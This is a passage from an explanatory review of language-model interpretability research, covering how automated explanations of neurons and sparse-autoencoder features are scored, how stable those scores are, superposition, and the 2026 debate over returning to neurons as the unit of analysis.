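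In detection, a language model reads the explanation and several texts, and decides which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the software marks some tokens in each text, and the model decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The researchers also tried two methods that use measurements instead of the model's judgments. Embedding scoring uses a small model to measure how similar each text is to the explanation. Surprisal scoring measures whether the explanation makes the text easier for a model to predict.

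The table gives the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each, mostly with Llama 3.1 70B. It also gives the rank correlation of each method's scores with simulation scores and with human ratings of 81 explanations.

| Method | Cost | Agreement with simulation | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | – | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
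| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | not given | 0.15 | 0.34 |

The slower version of simulation, which handles one token at a time, would cost $18,700. Fuzzing was much cheaper than simulation, and its scores agreed slightly better with people's judgments.

On features from Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, explanations had a median fuzzing score of 0.76 and a median detection score of 0.74. Random explanations scored 0.51 on both, about the same as guessing. Paulo and colleagues also found that explanations based only on the most activating texts, as in OpenAI's method, often failed on weaker activations. One such explanation described "the concept of a buffer" and had a detection score of 0.74. An explanation of the same feature based on texts from its whole activation range also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and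 scored 0.93. For another feature, the wider range of texts led to a much worse explanation than the top texts did.

Different scoring methods can give the same explanation very different scores. An explanation about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required the model to judge whether the marked text was a web address, while simulation required it to predict which parts of the address activated the feature, which the explanation didn't specify.

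Detection and fuzzing also don't fully solve the "don't stop" problem. If the inactive texts are random, few of them contain "stop", so an explanation that covers every "stop" will rarely lead to a visible mistake. In the "2000 and 2001" example, even 100 random texts would reveal the error less than 10% of the time. EleutherAI acknowledged this in its 2024 post on the pipeline and suggested taking the inactive texts from similar features, which should include more near misses. The post also reported that fuzzing failed badly on wrongly marked texts. When a model was given explanations as instructions for writing text, many of them did not lead it to write text that activated the feature.

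To test whether an explanation describes a feature's effect on the model, Paulo and colleagues developed intervention scoring. They change the feature's activation while the subject model writes, and give the resulting text to a second model. The score is the average increase in the log-probability that the second model assigns to the explanation *z*:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with intervention})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{text without it})\big]$$

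One feature had no simple pattern in the text that activated it, but it made the model write words about reputation. An explanation such as "words about reputation" becomes more probable given what the model wrote, so it gets a positive intervention score. The researchers compare only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough one can make any feature look interpretable by forcing the model to produce the same output every time. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A low score on the other tests can therefore mean that the explainer looked for a pattern in the text that activates the feature, when the pattern was in the feature's effect on the model's output.

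### Scores that depend on the choice of texts

Researchers now use these scores to compare SAEs, so a feature should get about the same score each time it is tested. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring on features of two models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between features. For simulation scores, this share was about zero when they drew a new random set of texts. The ten best features on one set were no more likely than chance to be among the ten best on another. When they kept the same texts and reworded the explanations, the share was 0.86 for one model and 0.93 for the other.

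This instability was hard to see in the average scores, which changed much less than the scores of individual features. Detection was the most stable method overall. Fuzzing scores changed considerably even when only the explanation's wording changed. The type of SAE accounted for less of the variation than the other choices did.

These results are about SAE features, but they may help explain what Huang and colleagues found. OpenAI scored each neuron on about ten texts. If those scores were similarly unstable, some of the 300 neurons had passed 0.8 partly by luck and would score lower on new texts.

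Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested how well a simple rule could score without using the explanation. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, GPT-4's simulator averaged 0.160. OpenAI's files list the five most activating texts for each neuron first. A rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for every token in the others scored 0.227, and beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 could not have used this rule because it didn't see the order of the texts. Chen also chose the rule after looking at the data, but the result still shows how much of the score depends on telling active texts from inactive ones. A rule given each text's true average activation, but no information about which tokens were active, scored 0.288.

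Chen found an even simpler shortcut in fuzzing data stored on Neuronpedia. The software had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in texts that activated the feature and 3.6 in texts that did not. A rule that only counted the marks, given the number of marks in the inactive texts, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of text. The language models that read the explanations were right 83.8% of the time. When Chen removed the shortcut and reran one of these models, its accuracy barely changed, so the models don't seem to have relied on it.

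Chen tested whether published rankings of features or SAEs were wrong and found no errors, but the test covered only 49 features and might have missed them. Chen also showed that a score can reflect the explanation when the texts are chosen more carefully. On new passages cut at random positions, one scoring model averaged 0.331 with the correct explanations and 0.013 with explanations shuffled between features. Chen recommends that researchers publish every score alongside the best score possible without the explanation.

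In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) take another approach to the problem of models grading other models' explanations. Their software compares explanations from three explainers and scores from three methods, then directs people to the features that most need checking. Kim and colleagues leave the final judgement to people because models may share the same mistakes, which makes agreement between them only limited evidence.

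### Good explanations of random networks

Even an accurate explanation may describe something the model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of different sizes and on copies with random weights. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The difference was larger in small models. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so that a repeated word had a different input each time, and scores fell to about chance.

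The control suggests why random networks score so well. A random network still processes the same word consistently, so an SAE can find a feature that is active whenever "bank" appears. "The word 'bank'" is then a correct explanation and deserves its high score, but it isn't evidence that the network has learned anything about banks. Heap and colleagues could tell the networks apart by measuring how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained models, but not in the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

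In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and restricted the SAE instead. Each SAE feature has a direction, which determines what it adds when the SAE reconstructs the model's activations. In one version, the researchers started with random directions and let each one turn by at most about 37 degrees during training. Explanations of this SAE's features had an average detection score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE.

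This version could still learn when each feature should be active, which is what the explanations describe, so its high scores are less surprising. When the researchers instead gave fixed random values to the part of the SAE that determines when features are active, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The score therefore changed with the activation patterns but was almost unaffected by limits on the directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

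## Whether single neurons are the right thing to explain

A one-sentence explanation suits a neuron that does one thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A single sentence about this neuron has to leave out most of these or be very vague.

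A simple calculation shows how much this costs. Suppose a neuron is equally active on *k* unrelated topics that are equally common, and GPT-4 names only one of them. Even if the simulator recognises that topic perfectly, the explanation score on random text is

$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{k-p}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

where *p* is the share of tokens that activate the neuron, usually a tiny number. The score is about 0.71 for two topics and 0.5 for four.

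### How superposition would produce such neurons

Superposition is a hypothesis about what causes the polysemanticity observed in neurons. Under this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of neurons that overlaps with those of other features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) studied the hypothesis in very small networks.

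Suppose a layer has four neurons and the network needs six features. Four neurons form six pairs, so each feature can have its own pair. Each neuron belongs to three pairs, so it is active for three unrelated features. If active neurons output 1, the next layer can check for a feature by adding up its two neurons and subtracting 1. The result is 1 for the feature that is present and 0 or less for the others.

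This fails when two features occur together. If they use separate pairs of neurons, all four neurons are active and all six features seem to be present. Researchers call such errors interference. Superposition is therefore useful mainly for features that are rarely active at the same time. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), *Toy Models of Superposition* and similar work found that in small networks the most common and important features had their own neurons, while rarer ones shared neurons.

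A neuron can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three. The simplest is a rotation. Two neurons can represent two features without interference, but if each feature is an equal mixture of the two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. The other two are features that the network doesn't represent as directions, and computations that don't divide into features. The cause determines the fix. Undoing the rotation is enough for a rotated layer, but a layer in superposition has to be explained with more units than it has neurons.

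### OpenAI's attempts to change the unit in 2023

OpenAI knew about this problem in 2023 and tried explaining directions instead of neurons. A direction gives each neuron in a layer a weight, and its activation is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. Leo Gao, who had the idea and ran the experiments, started from random directions in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. According to Atkinson and Feucht, he then alternated between two steps. In the first, GPT-4 explained the direction and simulated its activations. In the second, an optimiser held the simulated activations fixed and adjusted the direction's weights to raise the correlation between the true and simulated activations.

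The resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the researchers reported the same score that the optimiser was raising. With 6,400 weights to adjust, the optimiser may be able to build a mixture that tracks whatever concept GPT-4 proposed, even if GPT-2 XL never uses that mixture. The procedure also finds directions one at a time, so it doesn't give a set that together explains everything the layer does.

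The researchers also tried changing the activation function, which raised scores for some of OpenAI's models. Gabriel Goh suggested a sparse function, which keeps a layer's strongest activations and sets the rest to zero. This makes it harder for a network to spread a feature thinly over many neurons. Anthropic had found a similar gain in *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), where a person could quickly form a clear hypothesis about 60% of neurons, up from 35%. However, Anthropic's researchers saw signs that the network still carried other features in weaker activations, where they were harder to notice.

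### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves the language model as it is and learns a longer list of units from its activations. The encoder turns the activations *x* at one point in the model into a much longer list of feature activations *f*. The decoder then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The matrices *W* and the offsets *b* are what the SAE learns. Each column of *W*<sub>d</sub> is one feature's direction, which the decoder adds in proportion to the feature's activation. Training minimises the loss

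$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the total feature activation, which pushes most features to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Training also fixes the length of each direction, because the SAE could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking *f* and enlarging *W*<sub>d</sub>.

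In the four-neuron example, a feature that activates neurons 1 and 2 gives *x* = (1, 1, 0, 0). An SAE that copied the neurons would need two features with an activation of 1 each, for a penalty of 2λ. One feature that points along both neurons can reconstruct *x* with an activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower for the six original features than for the four neurons. It doesn't depend on what people find interpretable, which is an advantage over OpenAI's search for directions.

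Cunningham and colleagues tested whether SAE features were easier to explain by applying OpenAI's protocol to Pythia-70M, a small open model. Their main comparison used the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every block reads from and adds to. They scored 150 features per layer and compared them with single coordinates of that list, random directions, and directions from two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. In the early layers, the SAE features scored highest. Their lead shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last, perhaps because later features are best explained by their effect on the output.

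*Towards Monosemanticity* offers a more direct comparison, because it examines feed-forward neurons rather than single coordinates of the residual stream. Bricken and colleagues split a one-layer model's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A human rater scored neurons and features on a 14-point scale without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12.

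### OpenAI's 16 million features for GPT-4

Gao went on to lead OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which applied the method to GPT-4. The penalty on total activation weakens every feature, including those that should be active, so the OpenAI researchers replaced it with a TopK rule, which keeps the *k* largest feature activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active features directly and leaves reconstruction error as the main part of the loss.

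Large SAEs also tend to have many dead features, which never activate. Without countermeasures, as many as 90% of features were dead. To reduce this, the researchers initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss that trained dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. In their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens, only 7% were dead.

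The error fell predictably as the SAEs grew. For an SAE with *n* features, of which *k* are active per token, the researchers fitted

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_n \log n + \gamma \log k \log n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \log k}$$

where the Greek letters are fitted constants. The first term shrinks as *n* grows. The second doesn't depend on *n*, so it is the error that would remain with any number of features at that *k*. Larger subject models needed more features to reach the same error, which recalls the falling scores for larger subject models in 2023.

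A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee good features, so the researchers measured quality in other ways. They checked whether single features matched 61 known concepts for which they had labelled texts. They tested whether simple token patterns could predict when a feature was active, measuring both precision and recall. They also removed features one at a time to see whether each affected only a few of the model's possible next tokens. Larger SAEs generally did better on these measures and disrupted GPT-4's predictions less.

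The SAE's main limitation was that it lost much of the information in GPT-4's activations. When the researchers replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of its compute. Many features had no clear pattern. The SAE was also trained only on passages of 64 tokens, and OpenAI thought that a full map of a leading model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features.

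### Criticism of SAEs

Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that few people outside the field realised how large these losses were. Inserting one of the best SAEs at a single layer usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. This was hard to see in most papers because they reported the change in loss on a linear scale, although a rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Gao basically agreed, but wanted to judge SAEs on explainability too. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that nobody knew how to evaluate SAEs well, and guessed that they could be useful anyway.

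Simpler methods outperformed SAEs in two practical tests. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nanda's team tried to detect harmful requests. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, did better than classifiers that used SAE features, particularly on kinds of request that were missing from the training data. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Stanford researchers, compared ways of detecting concepts and of steering a model's output towards them. Prompting the model steered it best, a difference between two averages was among the best detectors, and SAEs were not competitive at either task. Later that year, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported that the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results.

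Defenders of SAEs replied that these tests favoured the baselines. A probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know which concept to look for. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025) accepted the negative results but mainly argued that SAEs are still useful for finding concepts nobody has specified in advance. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) found that many earlier tests had picked features by the text that activates them, and that picking them by their effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective. These replies leave SAEs a role in exploration, but they don't show that SAE features are the units a model computes with.

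*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) questions the assumption that each direction stands for one concept. Hewitt trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly it was applied. Under the assumption, changing the strength should only change how much of one concept is present. A catalogue of directions may therefore be an incomplete description of what a model does.

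### Cammarata's case for returning to neurons

Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea for OpenAI's 2023 project, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In October 2026 he published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he presents as a working hypothesis. He argues that the field misdiagnosed its best-known examples of superposition, some of which he helped find, and that researchers can study neurons directly without first untangling them.

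The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Gao Yunyi (2026), in the Chinese article *Overturning Everything*, describes how Cammarata re-examined it. To study a neuron, researchers used to generate an image that activated it as strongly as possible. Because the network had trained on so many animals, fur and whiskers appeared in these images whatever the neuron detected. Better tools showed that the neuron responded to V shapes, including foxes' pointed faces and the jets from a fireboat, and that round shapes suppressed it. A broad enough label can cover almost any list of objects, but the fireboat is stronger evidence because neither "cat" nor "car" would have predicted it.

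Cammarata also tried to force superposition by cutting one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. If networks pack unrelated features together when they have too few neurons, each of these ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated features. Instead, each covered a broader category, such as curves at every angle. This counts against superposition in that layer, but it is a weaker test of rare features, which small networks packed together in the earlier research. Cammarata also found that SAE features responded to a wider range of inputs than the original neurons.

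He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. As a network trains, a neuron starts responding to something related to what it already detects, and then to something related to that. In one language model, a neuron that first responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated, but each step between them makes sense. Under superposition, by contrast, unrelated things can share a neuron as long as they rarely occur together.

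### Comparing 90% with 1.7%

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata examined neurons' positive and negative activations, or poles, separately, as Transluce also did in Llama. He estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main job, though many of these also have minor uses close to it. About 7% do two related things, and he cannot yet explain 2–4%. The essay contrasts these figures with the 1.7% of neurons that counted as interpretable in 2023, but the two results measure different things.

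| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Whole neuron | One pole of a neuron |
| Standard | Explanation captures over half the variance in activations | Activations share one main job |
| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 90% |

The 2023 figure comes from a prediction test, which a neuron can fail because the explainer or simulator is weak. The 2026 figure comes from judging whether a neuron's activations belong together. The "iy" neuron could be judged to have one function with offshoots, but an explanation that mentioned only "iy" would miss "do it yourself" and score lower on the prediction test. A neuron with a different function at each pole can also count as two successes.

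Cammarata warns that the share also depends on the activation threshold and on what counts as "one thing". For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so it seems to respond to more things as weaker activations are included. He says he gave a number mainly because early readers wanted one. His estimate is therefore not evidence that explanation scores have risen from 1.7% to 90%.

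### The companion paper and the replies

The essay drew immediate criticism, collected in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of *AxBench*, called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Nanda found the essay interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

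The technical paper he had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. The researchers studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so they did not repeat the 90% audit. This model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They then traced which earlier parts of the network drive each neuron and which later parts use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that clearly dominated, though some were polysemantic.

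Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active on a passage, but this was easy because the inactive passages were random text. In a harder test, similar to OpenAI's ablation scoring, activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, but the test covers only the neuron's strong activations.

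Other work also supports the return to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that tracing a model's computation takes no more neurons than SAE features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct added "John" both on a question about password cracking, for the program John the Ripper, and on a question about the Gospels, for the author of the fourth Gospel. Transluce's description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

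These results don't rule out superposition elsewhere in a model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Researchers at Anthropic still disagree about the neurons. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), written two months before Cammarata's essay, treats neurons as polysemantic and starts from SAE-like features instead.

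*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the most detailed reply so far, measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire had left out the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token. Including those neurons raised the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule, in the model Goodfire tested, from 7.8% to about 18%. Explaining one prediction of a large model may therefore require reading hundreds of thousands of neuron descriptions, even if each is short. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate in a separate labelling study.
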